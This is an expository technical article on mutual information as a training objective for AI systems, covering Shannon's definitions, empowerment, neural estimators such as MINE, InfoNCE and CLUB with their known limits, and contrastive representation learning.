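# Mutual-Information Objectives for AI Agents and Their Use in Alignment

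## Mutual information and what it ignores

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. The concept comes from the study of noisy communication lines, but AI researchers also use it as an objective, training a system to raise or lower the mutual information between two chosen variables. These may be an image and a neural network's internal summary of it, a robot's movements and its later sensor readings, or a language model's written reasoning and the answer it then gives. Some of this work aims to improve performance, and some aims at safety, for instance by building assistants that leave people able to act for themselves. Whether such an objective produces what its designers want depends on what mutual information measures and what it ignores.

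### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measured the uncertainty of a variable X by its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the values that X can take. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0, and a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes to 0.469 bits. For an outcome with two possibilities the entropy depends only on the probability p of one of them, and the usual shorthand is h(p), so that h(0.1) = h(0.9) = 0.469. Entropy also has a practical meaning. A long run of N independent outcomes takes about N × H(X) binary digits to write down, and no code does better on average.

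Suppose now that someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a clerk calls out the result but gets it wrong one time in ten, whichever side is up. Let X be the coin and Y the call. Before the call the listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. After the call "heads" the listener gives heads a probability of 0.9, which leaves h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and "tails" leaves the same. The average uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), and mutual information is the reduction:

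I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits.

A clerk who reports nine tosses in ten correctly conveys only 0.531 bits per toss, because the recipient does not know which reports are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. Subtracting the errors would give 990 bits a second, but the correct figure is 919. At an error rate of one half, the same subtraction would give 500 bits a second, even though the recipient could do as well by tossing a coin. A clerk who stays silent on one toss in ten and is right on all the others conveys 0.9 bits per toss, because the recipient knows which tosses are missing.

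An equivalent definition compares the world as it is with a world in which the two variables have nothing to do with each other. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, write it as

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones. If coin and call were independent, each of the four combinations would have probability 0.25. In fact the two correct combinations have probability 0.45 each and the two wrong ones 0.05 each. Correct calls contribute 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 = 0.763 bits to the sum, wrong calls take away 0.232, and the total is again 0.531. Any single wrong call misleads the listener; the positive figure is an average.

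### Conditional information and capacity

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is what Y tells us about X beyond what Z already tells us. It can be larger or smaller than I(X;Y). Let E record whether the clerk erred on this toss. Taken alone, E is worthless as a guide to the coin, because errors are equally likely on either side, and so I(X;E) = 0. To a listener who has heard the call, E settles the matter, and I(X;E|Y) = 0.469 bits, exactly the uncertainty that the call left behind. The amounts add up by what is known as the chain rule:

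I(X;Y,E) = I(X;Y) + I(X;E|Y) = 0.531 + 0.469 = 1 bit.

Shannon proved that this remainder is also the minimum capacity needed for a second channel that carries corrections to the receiver. With that capacity, an observer who sees both the input and the output can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors.

Conditioning on one source lowers the mutual information from another when the two overlap. Suppose a second clerk watches the same coin and makes independent errors at the same rate. This clerk's call conveys 0.531 bits to someone who has heard nothing but only 0.211 bits to someone who has already heard a colleague's call, and it would add nothing for the second listener if the clerk just repeated the colleague.

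Mutual information depends on the coin as well as the clerk. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the same clerk conveys 0.211 bits per toss, and if it has two heads, none at all, though the clerk is no less accurate than before. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

A fair coin maximizes the mutual information for this clerk, so the capacity is 0.531 bits per call. Shannon showed that a sender who places the coin by hand can, with a suitable code spread over many calls, send messages at any rate below this capacity with as few errors as desired, but at no rate above it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), named the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings empowerment.

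### Direction, labels and importance

Mutual information is symmetric because H(X) − H(X|Y) always equals H(Y) − H(Y|X). The call provides as much information about the coin as the coin does about the call, so the figure of 0.531 doesn't show which came first. If the clerk instead called at random and an assistant then laid the coin to match, making a mistake one time in ten, every combination of coin and call would have the same probability as before. The mutual information would therefore be the same, even though the call would now influence the coin. A common cause of both could also produce the same probabilities.

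Klyubin and colleagues call mutual information "acausal" for this reason, and call capacity causal because it presupposes complete control over the input. Capacity measures influence only if that control is real. If an analyst estimates p(y|x) from records in which a third factor moved both variables, the capacity formula will still give a positive number of bits, even if x has no influence on y.

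Mutual information also ignores which word stands for which outcome. Suppose the clerk swaps "heads" and "tails" in his calls but makes the same slips as before. He is now wrong nine times in ten, and the mutual information is still 0.531 bits, because h(0.9) = h(0.1). A listener who knows about the swap is no worse off, but one who takes the calls at face value and bets on them now loses nine bets in ten instead of winning nine.

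In general, renaming the values of either variable one-to-one leaves mutual information unchanged. Tschannen and colleagues state the continuous version, in which any smooth invertible transformation of either variable has no effect. Shannon gave the reason when he separated distortion from noise. If a distortion never turns two different signals into the same one, the recipient can in principle reverse it. In practice, the recipient has to know the transformation and be able to invert it, and mutual information doesn't measure whether anyone can. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the same invariance applies when the relabelling lies between a person's goals and what a machine delivers.

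The count also doesn't depend on what the coin decides. The clerk's call carries 0.531 bits whether the coin settles who kicks off a football match or which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. In his introduction to the book edition of Shannon's theory (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*), Weaver wrote that a message heavy with meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent as regards information.

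Ignoring how much a message matters is harmless when measuring a telephone line, but it affects what a system chooses when it maximises mutual information. Information about independent events adds up, so two error-prone calls about two football matches convey 1.062 bits, more than the 1 bit in a perfectly reliable call about the ventilator. A system that maximised total information, and could arrange either the football calls or the ventilator call but not both, would choose the football calls. The problem is worse for rare events. A disaster that strikes one day in a thousand has a daily entropy of h(0.001) = 0.011 bits, and even a flawless alarm can convey no more than that, about a forty-sixth of what the unreliable clerk conveys about a coin.

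### Processing cannot add information

Suppose that a junior clerk, who cannot see the coin, listens to the first clerk and passes the call on, also with one error in ten. The message that arrives is wrong 18% of the time, and it carries 1 − h(0.18) = 0.320 bits about the coin, down from 0.531. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. If X, Y and Z form a Markov chain X → Y → Z, which means that Z depends on X only through Y, or in symbols that I(X;Z|Y) = 0, then

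I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof uses the chain rule to expand I(X;Y,Z) in two ways, as I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) and as I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The Markov condition makes I(X;Z|Y) zero, so I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z). The subtracted term is never negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Relabelling invariance follows because if Z is a renaming of Y, then Y is also a renaming of Z, so the inequality holds in both directions and I(X;Z) = I(X;Y).

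The data processing inequality means that a network which receives only a photograph cannot hold more information about the scene than the photograph does. The network can hold that information in a more convenient form, but this does not increase the mutual information.

The proof above depends on the Markov condition. If the junior clerk looks at the coin, the second message may well be more informative than the first. With agents the condition fails in less obvious ways, because agents observe before they act. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a small example, which can be restated with a coin. A person privately hopes for heads or for tails, watches a toss that nobody can influence, and then says "yes" if the hope came true and "no" if it did not. The hope and the coin are independent. But anyone who has heard the word can work out the coin from the hope, so the hope is informative about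 the coin given the word. This means that hope → word → coin is not a Markov chain, even though speaking is the only thing the person does, and the proof does not apply. For agents that react to what they see, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead use directed information, a variant of mutual information due to the information theorist James Massey (1990). At each step, it counts only the information that the actions so far give about the next state beyond what the earlier states already give.

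### From a measurement to an objective

Shannon took the noise of a line as given and asked how fast messages could travel along it. Four decades later, Ralph Linsker at IBM turned mutual information into a design principle. *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network* (1987) proposed that each layer of a perceptual network should transform its input so that the output conveys as much information as possible about that input, subject to constraints and in the presence of noise. Linsker was calling this idea infomax by the time *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* (1988) solved the problem for linear filters with Gaussian inputs. When neighbouring inputs were correlated, maximisation produced filters with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, as well as filters sensitive to change over time, although the objective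 specified neither.

Linsker's calculations already show some of the gaps. The information rate could grow indefinitely without a limit on the weights, so he had to add one, and he called his first choice quite arbitrary. Maximizing the rate also didn't fully determine the filter. In the simplest model, very different-looking filters reached the same rate, and turning excitation into inhibition throughout didn't change it. Linsker also distinguished infomax, in which the designer chooses the mapping for inputs set by the environment, from a capacity calculation, which chooses the inputs for a fixed mapping.

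Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied channel capacity to agents in two papers of 2005, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They treated an agent's actuators as the sender and its sensors, some steps later, as the receiver.

Mutual-information objectives appeal to safety researchers because they require no reward function, labels or model of human values, which are the things people find hardest to specify correctly for a capable system. Klyubin and colleagues objected that utility functions have to be written and adjusted case by case. They saw the main advantage of information theory as providing a measure that does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states. In 1992, Linsker likewise presented infomax as a form of learning that needs no "desired" output for comparison. Another motive, mentioned by Ruiz-Serra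 and colleagues, is that anyone worried that AI systems will gather power, or that people will gradually lose it, needs a way to measure power.

Designers still have to specify what matters when they choose the variables. If the state of a coin on a table is the side that faces up, it holds at most 1 bit. If the state also includes the direction in which the coin's design points, to the nearest degree, it holds up to 8.5 bits more, and an agent rewarded for influence over that state can gain far more by rotating the coin than by turning it over. Deciding that only the side matters is a value judgement that someone has to make.

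Ruiz-Serra and colleagues classify mutual-information objectives for agents by which pair of variables they use, who holds the hidden variable, and whether training maximises or minimises the mutual information. The scheme also covers objectives that involve no agent if the second criterion is broadened slightly to whose variables they are.

| Objective | Which pair | Whose variables | Direction |
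|---|---|---|---|
| Representation learning | An input and the network's representation of it, or the representations of two views of one input | The data's and the model's | Maximise |
| Empowerment | Actions and later states or observations | The agent's own, or those of a person whom the agent assists | Maximise |
| Skill discovery | A code that selects a behaviour and the states that follow | The agent's own | Maximise |
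| Independence | A representation and an attribute such as a person's sex | The model's representation, the person's attribute | Minimise |
| Compression | An input and its representation, while the representation keeps information about a target | The data's and the model's | Minimise |
| Legible reasoning | The reasoning a language model writes and its final output | The model's | Maximise |

Mutual information stays the same when labels are swapped, and whether that matters depends on whose labels they are. An agent that invents its own code for its behaviours can exchange number three and number seven without loss, since the numbers are arbitrary, but a person's goals already have meanings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the same formula is harmless in skill discovery but has a serious defect when an assistant applies it to a person's goals.

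The invariance becomes useful when the goal is to minimise mutual information. If the mutual information between a representation and a person's sex is exactly zero, it stays zero under any renaming. By the data-processing inequality, no later stage that uses only the representation can recover the person's sex.

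## Estimating mutual information with neural networks

The clerk's 0.531 bits came from four known probabilities. For images, text or a robot's long trajectories, researchers don't know the probabilities and have only samples. They can't estimate the probabilities by counting how often each value occurs, because there are far too many possible values. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ values, so a collection of a million pairs of such images may well have no repeated images. In that case, every pair has an observed frequency of one in a million, and so does each image in it. The formula for mutual information then gives log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9 bits, whether the paired images are related or not.

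Older estimators use distances between neighbouring samples instead of exact matches. They work well in a few dimensions, but the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) tested the standard nearest-neighbour method on Gaussian variables whose 1 bit of mutual information came from a single pair of coordinates. Once each variable had 13 or more coordinates, even 10,000 samples did not bring the error below 0.1 bits.

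Neural methods replace the unknown mutual information with a variational bound, an expression that provably lies below or above it. Training adjusts an auxiliary model within this expression to make the bound as tight as possible.

### Guessing one variable from the other

The simplest such bound, published by David Barber and Felix Agakov in 2003, uses an auxiliary decoder q(x|y) that guesses X from Y. The derivation starts from the definition,

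I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + E[log₂ p(x|y)],

where E is the average over real pairs. Nobody knows p(x|y), so the next step multiplies and divides by the decoder's probability inside the logarithm:

E[log₂ p(x|y)] = E[log₂ q(x|y)] + E[log₂ (p(x|y) / q(x|y))].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's guesses, averaged over Y. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

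I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log₂ q(x|y)].

We can estimate the average on the right from samples and increase it by gradient ascent. The bound is exact when the decoder's probabilities match the true ones.

The clerk who is wrong one time in ten conveys 0.531 bits, but the estimate depends on the decoder. A decoder that assigns the called side a probability of 0.9 gives the full 0.531 bits. An overconfident decoder that assigns it 0.99 gives 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.99 + 0.1 log₂ 0.01 = 0.323 bits, and one that ignores the call and always answers fifty-fifty gives 0.

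The entropy H(X) is usually unknown for images, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that training doesn't require it. If X is the data and Y a learned representation, H(X) is a constant, and the rest of the bound can still be used to compare how well the decoder predicts X from different representations. A harder problem is that the decoder has to assign a probability to every possible image or video.

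### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

Critics avoid that problem. A critic is a function f(x,y), usually a neural network, that assigns a score to a pair. Poole and colleagues obtain the critic bounds from Barber and Agakov's by choosing a decoder of the form q(x|y) = p(x) 2^f(x,y) / Z(y), where Z(y) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The unknown p(x) then cancels against H(X). One more inequality gives a bound named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan:

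I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[f(x,y)] − log₂ E_shuffled[2^f(x,y)].

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs matched at random. The best critic is log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], the logarithm in the definition of mutual information. With this critic, the first term equals I(X;Y) and the second is log₂ 1 = 0, so the bound is exact.

In 2018, Belghazi and colleagues proposed MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), which trains a neural network as the critic and replaces the two expectations with sample averages. Poole and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so subtracting it biases the estimate upward, while an imperfect critic biases it downward. A related bound by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (NWJ) has no logarithm, so it avoids this upward bias.

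InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018, turns the comparison into a multiple-choice test. For a given y, the critic scores K candidates, namely the true partner x₁ and K−1 others picked at random. Dividing 2^f for each candidate by the sum over all of them turns the scores into probabilities, and the bound is

I(X;Y) ≥ log₂ K + E[log₂ (2^f(x₁,y) / Σⱼ 2^f(xⱼ,y))].

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the right answer. It cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0 and the bound cannot exceed log₂ K. With 16 candidates, the bound is at most 4 bits. Reaching 20 bits takes at least 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million. Song and Ermon (2019) note in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that scoring a batch of n pairs takes n² evaluations of the critic. A batch of a million pairs would therefore take about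 a trillion evaluations.

The real ceiling is lower still. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that when the true value is I bits, InfoNCE cannot exceed I − log₂(1 + (2^I − 1)/K), however good the critic. Some values of this formula:

| True information (bits) | Candidates K | log₂ K | Highest possible InfoNCE value |
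|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 3.05 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 19.00 |

### What samples can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that replacing InfoNCE with a better formula cannot remove the problem. Suppose a procedure computes a number from N samples and, for every distribution, that number is at or below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 0.99. Then if N is at least 50, the number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) with a probability of at least 0.96, again for every distribution. A million samples can therefore guarantee no more than about 47 bits of mutual information, and guaranteeing 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

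The proof uses the fact that samples may not distinguish a large finite collection from a practically infinite one. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of X, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on that entropy. Suppose that N draws from a huge collection of images produce no repeats. The collection may be practically infinite, or it may contain only some multiple of N² images, since by the birthday paradox repeats would be unlikely there too. The entropy of the smaller collection is at most the logarithm of its size, roughly 2 log N plus a constant. The samples look the same in both cases, so a procedure whose bound must hold for the smaller collection has to give a similarly low bound for the larger one.

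The theorem limits what can be guaranteed about an estimate, but an estimate may still happen to be accurate. It applies only to "distribution-free" bounds, which assume nothing about the data. The original MINE paper claimed that a moderate number of samples is enough for a high-confidence estimate, but McAllester and Stratos traced that claim to a misapplied inequality.

Bounds like MINE and NWJ can exceed the logarithm of the batch size, but they become erratic because their second term averages an exponential, which a few very rare pairs can dominate. Song and Ermon proved that, even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n shuffled pairs is at least (e^I − 1)/n, with I in nats. For MINE, they proved the same growth in the limit of many samples. At 10 bits of true information and 128 shuffled pairs, the formula gives a standard deviation of at least 4.1 bits. At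 20 bits, it gives at least 131 bits, more than six times the true value. Keeping the variance constant requires a batch that grows exponentially with the information, as does keeping InfoNCE's bias small.

To reduce variance, Song and Ermon's SMILE estimator clips extreme values of the exponential before averaging. In some of their tests, its variance was nearly two orders of magnitude lower than NWJ's, with similar bias. However, clipping means the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information.

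McAllester and Stratos also gave up the guarantee. They trained one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracted the second model's average loss from the first's. They tested this method on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 153 bits, with 128 samples at each training step. It estimated 150 bits, MINE 50, and InfoNCE 7, its maximum. They had tuned every method against the known answer, so these figures are each method's best. On English–German sentence pairs, their method estimated 55 bits. The true value is unknown, but for randomly shuffled pairs the method estimated −2.6 bits, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative.

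When the true value is unknown, one can check whether an estimator obeys the laws of mutual information. Song and Ermon did this with photographs and handwritten digits, using an image as X and its top rows as Y. The mutual information for two independent images and their top rows should be twice that for one. With the critic-based estimators, this ratio fell from 2 towards 1 as Y included more rows. No estimator passed every test. One built from generative models of the images passed this test almost perfectly but failed others, including the requirement that the estimate be zero for independent variables.

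### Lowering a bound proves nothing

Barber and Agakov's inequality gives a lower bound on mutual information, which is below the true value by however much the decoder falls short of the best possible one. The bound is therefore more useful for someone trying to increase information than for someone trying to reduce it. If it rises to 3 bits on fresh data, at least 3 bits are present, apart from sampling error. If it falls to zero, the information may be gone, or it may still be there in a form the decoder cannot read.

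Suppose a representation consists of two binary digits and must not reveal how a fair coin landed. The first digit is random. The second equals the first if the coin shows heads and differs from it if the coin shows tails. Neither digit alone gives any information about the coin, and a decoder that can only weigh the digits separately and add up the results does no better than guessing, so its lower bound on the mutual information is 0 bits. But comparing the digits reveals how the coin landed, so the mutual information is actually 1 bit, the maximum. The same weakness affects methods that remove a sensitive attribute by training a representation to defeat an adversary that tries to predict it.

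Certifying independence takes an upper bound. One is available if Y is the output of a network to which the designers add noise of a known kind, because then they know p(y|x). They can choose any distribution r(y) as a stand-in for the unknown p(y), and

I(X;Y) ≤ E[log₂ (p(y|x) / r(y))].

A poor choice of r(y) can only make this bound too high, so lowering the bound still limits the information. But p(y|x) is often unknown. For example, a designer who wants a representation to be independent of a person's sex does not know the probability of each sex given the representation.

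CLUB, a contrastive upper bound from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, was meant to cover such cases too. If p(y|x) is known, it is

I_CLUB = E_real[log₂ p(y|x)] − E_shuffled[log₂ p(y|x)].

The bound exceeds the true mutual information by the average over y of log₂ p(y) − E_x[log₂ p(y|x)]. Since p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over x, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, this excess is never negative. It is zero only if X and Y are independent. But the bound can be loose. For the clerk it gives 1.268 bits, which is more than twice the true 0.531 and above the 1-bit maximum for a coin flip.

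When p(y|x) is unknown, Cheng and colleagues train a model q(y|x) to replace it. They prove that the resulting estimate is still an upper bound if the learned joint distribution, q(y|x)p(x), is at least as close in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the true joint distribution as to the product of the marginals, p(x)p(y). The difference between the two divergences equals the learned CLUB value minus the true mutual information, so the condition holds exactly when the bound does, and checking it is no easier than measuring the mutual information itself. In the example of the two digits, a model that can only weigh the digits separately predicts fifty-fifty, and learned CLUB gives 0 bits instead of 1.

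Cheng and colleagues also show that if the auxiliary model q(y|x) is within ε of the true conditional distribution, the learned estimate either remains an upper bound on the mutual information or differs from it by less than ε. The method is therefore sound when the auxiliary model is good, but a low estimate can result from a weak model as well as from successful removal of information. During training, the model also has to stay accurate while the representation changes at every step.

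### Estimation in high dimensions since 2024

Recent benchmarks use realistic data whose mutual information is known. Gowri and colleagues drew pairs of correlated binary labels and replaced each label with a random image of the matching handwritten digit, 0 or 1. Because each image reveals its label, the two images have the same mutual information as the two labels.

*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) compared seven critic-based estimators on Gaussian data, images and text. On Gaussian data with 2 bits of true mutual information, all seven had mean squared errors between 0.115 and 0.142. At 10 bits, the error was 1.26 for the best version of SMILE, 1.97 for MINE, 18.4 for InfoNCE (a typical miss of more than 4 bits) and about ten million for the plain Donsker–Varadhan estimate. SMILE did best on text, but MINE and NWJ did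 better than SMILE on images when the true mutual information was large.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, also found that no estimator was best in every case. Their comparison included nearest-neighbour methods and a newer type of estimator based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. The diffusion-based estimator compares a model of the real pairs with one of independent pairs and adds up the differences over all noise levels. It has no ceiling like log K, but it takes more computation, and Foresti and colleagues reject the common assumption that methods that need more computation are always better. They list exponential sample requirements, numerical instability and sensitivity to small amounts of added noise among the remaining problems. *Information Estimation with Discrete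 Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to discrete data and reports good results for variables with 1,024 dimensions, though that test used a million samples and the true mutual information was only 0.5.

Another approach assumes that the dependence between two variables is simpler than the variables themselves. Gowri and colleagues trained networks to compress each variable to eight numbers, from which other networks could reconstruct both variables. They then applied the nearest-neighbour method to the compressed versions. With 2,000 samples, MINE, InfoNCE and the plain nearest-neighbour method failed almost completely above 100 dimensions. The new method remained stable up to 5,000 dimensions, provided that only a few of them were correlated. It got worse as more dimensions were correlated, and had no advantage when all of them were. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High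 Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) reports reliable estimates under a similar assumption for 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples, using a procedure that adds consistency checks and confidence intervals.

High dimension alone is thus no longer the main obstacle to estimating mutual information. Researchers can measure a bit or two of information between variables with thousands of dimensions if only a few of those dimensions carry the dependence. Estimates are much less reliable when the dependence is complicated or when the variables share tens of bits, as a text and its translation probably do.

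### Training against an estimate

An estimate of mutual information that is good enough for measurement may still fail as a training objective. Unlike measurement, training changes the two variables, and it favours any change that moves the estimate in the desired direction. Such a change can alter the mutual information itself or only the estimator's error.

In the simplest failure, the critic memorises its training pairs. Suppose X and Y are independent, and the critic scores every real pair in the training set 100 and every shuffled pair 0. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate on those samples is 100 − log₂ 1 = 100 bits, although the true mutual information is 0. Computing the estimate on new pairs exposes the error, because the critic has not memorised them.

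An estimate can be wrong even on fresh data. Tschannen and colleagues trained networks that were invertible by construction, so the true mutual information could not change, but the estimate on test data still rose. InfoNCE has a further problem near its ceiling, which is 4 bits with 16 candidates. A system that already scores close to 4 bits gains almost nothing by conveying a fifth, and the objective does not determine which 4 bits it conveys.

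Song and Ermon concluded that optimising such estimates does not necessarily optimise mutual information, and that the method's practical successes may have little to do with mutual information. Later evidence is consistent with this. Ryu and colleagues repaired InfoNCE by adding the option that none of the candidates is the true partner. This made its estimates of mutual information much more accurate, but the representations trained with the repaired objective were no better on later tasks.

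A network trained to minimise information can learn to lower the decoder's score without removing the information. If the decoder weighs digits separately, for example, the network can encode the coin in a combination of two digits. An auditor can check for this by freezing the finished representation and training new, stronger decoders on it. If one of them recovers the coin, the removal has failed. Even if none does, a still stronger decoder might.

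## Maximising the information in a representation

A network that recognises objects first turns each photograph into a representation, a list of numbers that later stages use in place of the pixels. Labels are expensive, so researchers would like to learn the representation from unlabelled photographs and bring in labels only at the end. Linsker's infomax principle offers an objective for this. The argument for it runs as follows:

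1. A good representation serves tasks that nobody has specified yet.
2. Such a task may need any of the information in the input.
3. By the data-processing inequality, no later stage can recover what the representation leaves out.
4. The representation g(X) should therefore keep as much information about the input X as possible, which means maximising I(X;g(X)).

An exact copy of the photograph satisfies step 4 perfectly but doesn't make the later stages' work any easier. The argument shows that a useful representation must contain the information, but the information must also be easy to extract. Step 2 is also a problem when the representation is too small to hold everything, because it gives no reason to prefer one bit to another. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) point out in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* that an image may contain thousands of bits, while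 a label that picks out one of 1,024 categories has only 10. A 10-bit representation would score as well by storing 10 bits of camera noise as by storing the label.

### Contrastive predictive coding and Deep InfoMax

Two methods from 2018 revived infomax for deep networks, and both changed the objective so that it no longer weights all bits equally. Contrastive predictive coding, by van den Oord and colleagues, aims to keep information shared by different parts of a signal and drop noise local to one part. In their speech model, an encoder turns every 10 milliseconds of sound into a vector, and a second network summarises all the vectors so far. InfoNCE trains both networks to identify the true vector at each of the next 12 steps using the summary.

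How far ahead the model predicts greatly affects how useful its representation is. Neighbouring moments of sound are so alike that predicting the next one takes little knowledge of speech. When the model was trained to predict two future steps, a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the representation, identified the correct speech sound out of 41 in 28.5% of cases, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network. Training on 12 steps raised this to 64.6%, compared with 74.6% for a network of the same design trained on labels. With the 12-step representation, a linear classifier also identified the correct speaker out of 251 in 97.4% of cases.

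*Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) presents a method called Deep InfoMax and compares two versions of it. The global version maximises the information between a whole image and a vector of 64 numbers. The local version divides the image into a grid of patches and maximises the average information between the vector and each patch. Suppose the vector can hold 10 bits and the grid has 49 patches. If the vector stores 10 bits of noise found in only one patch, the global objective counts all 10 bits, but the local objective counts only 10/49 ≈ 0.2 bits. If the vector stores 10 bits that every patch reveals, both objectives count 10 bits.

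The local version did much better on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A small neural network given only the 64 numbers named the right class 43.2% of the time after global training and 69.1% after the best local training. Hjelm and colleagues also combined the two objectives. By MINE's estimate, the combined version held the most information of the seven models compared, 101.65 against 45.09 for the local version. However, a linear classifier was right only 18.6% of the time with the combined version, against 49.6% with the local version. Estimates this large are unreliable, but the ordering is plausible because a decoder could also rebuild the images more faithfully from the combined version.

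Both methods measure the information between two views of the same input, such as past and future sound or a patch and the whole image. Tschannen and colleagues show that this is a lower bound on what infomax would maximise:

I(g₁(X₁);g₂(X₂)) ≤ I(X;g₁(X₁),g₂(X₂)),

where X₁ and X₂ are the views and g₁ and g₂ their encoders. Formally, then, the two-view methods are a way of doing infomax. In practice they abandon step 2 of the argument, since information that appears in only one view earns nothing. InfoNCE went on to become a basic ingredient of influential image systems such as SimCLR, MoCo and CLIP, as *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) notes.

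### Equal information, unequal usefulness

Tschannen and colleagues tested whether mutual information explains the success of these methods. They cut images of handwritten digits in half and trained one encoder for the top and another for the bottom, maximising an estimate of the mutual information between the two representations. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of the top half is about 85% accurate, and networks trained on labels reach about 94%.

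Their invertible encoders kept the information at its maximum throughout, yet the accuracy of a linear classifier still rose during training, to above its level on raw pixels. The researchers then trained the same architecture to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. Accuracy fell well below its level on raw pixels, with the information still at its maximum. They add a thought experiment in which a lossless compressed file, such as a PNG, keeps everything in the image, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on its bits than on the pixels.

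Another experiment used encoders that could lose information. They started as near-copies of the input, which is already the best solution for mutual information, so an objective that really maximised information would not have changed them. The researchers added the same faint random noise to both halves, so that an encoder that dropped the noise would lose information the halves shared. Training still made the encoders steadily harder to invert, apparently because they suppressed much of the noise, while the estimate and the accuracy both rose.

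The choice of critic also affects the quality of the representation. With the NWJ bound, the most flexible of three critics gave the highest estimate of mutual information but a representation barely better than raw pixels. The simplest critic, which multiplies the two representations together through a matrix of weights, gave the lowest estimate and the best representation. On the infomax view, a more flexible critic should have helped, because it can only tighten the bound.

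Finally, the researchers trained two kinds of encoder of similar size until both reached the same value of the estimate. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, and the other was fully connected. The convolutional representations were clearly better, even though the two kinds did equally well when trained on labels.

These results concern small images and a linear classifier. A sufficiently powerful classifier could undo any invertible encoding, so by that standard all invertible encoders would be equally good. Tschannen and colleagues accept that a strongly nonlinear classifier might score higher, but argue that relying on one defeats the purpose of a representation, which is to let later tasks be learned from little data.

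### Why contrastive methods work

Tschannen and colleagues offer an alternative explanation based on metric learning, a family of methods that place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. If both views share an encoder and the critic is a plain inner product, InfoNCE is the same, up to constants and sign, as a loss that metric learning researchers already used. This would explain why simple critics did well despite giving loose bounds. They force the encoder to express similarity as closeness, which a linear classifier can use.

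It would also explain why the choice of wrong candidates matters. InfoNCE is a valid bound only if these candidates are independent draws. Van den Oord and colleagues broke that condition by taking all the candidates from the same speaker, and accuracy on speech sounds rose slightly, from 64.6% to 65.5%. When all the candidates have the same voice, recognising the voice doesn't help, so the encoder has to attend to the sounds.

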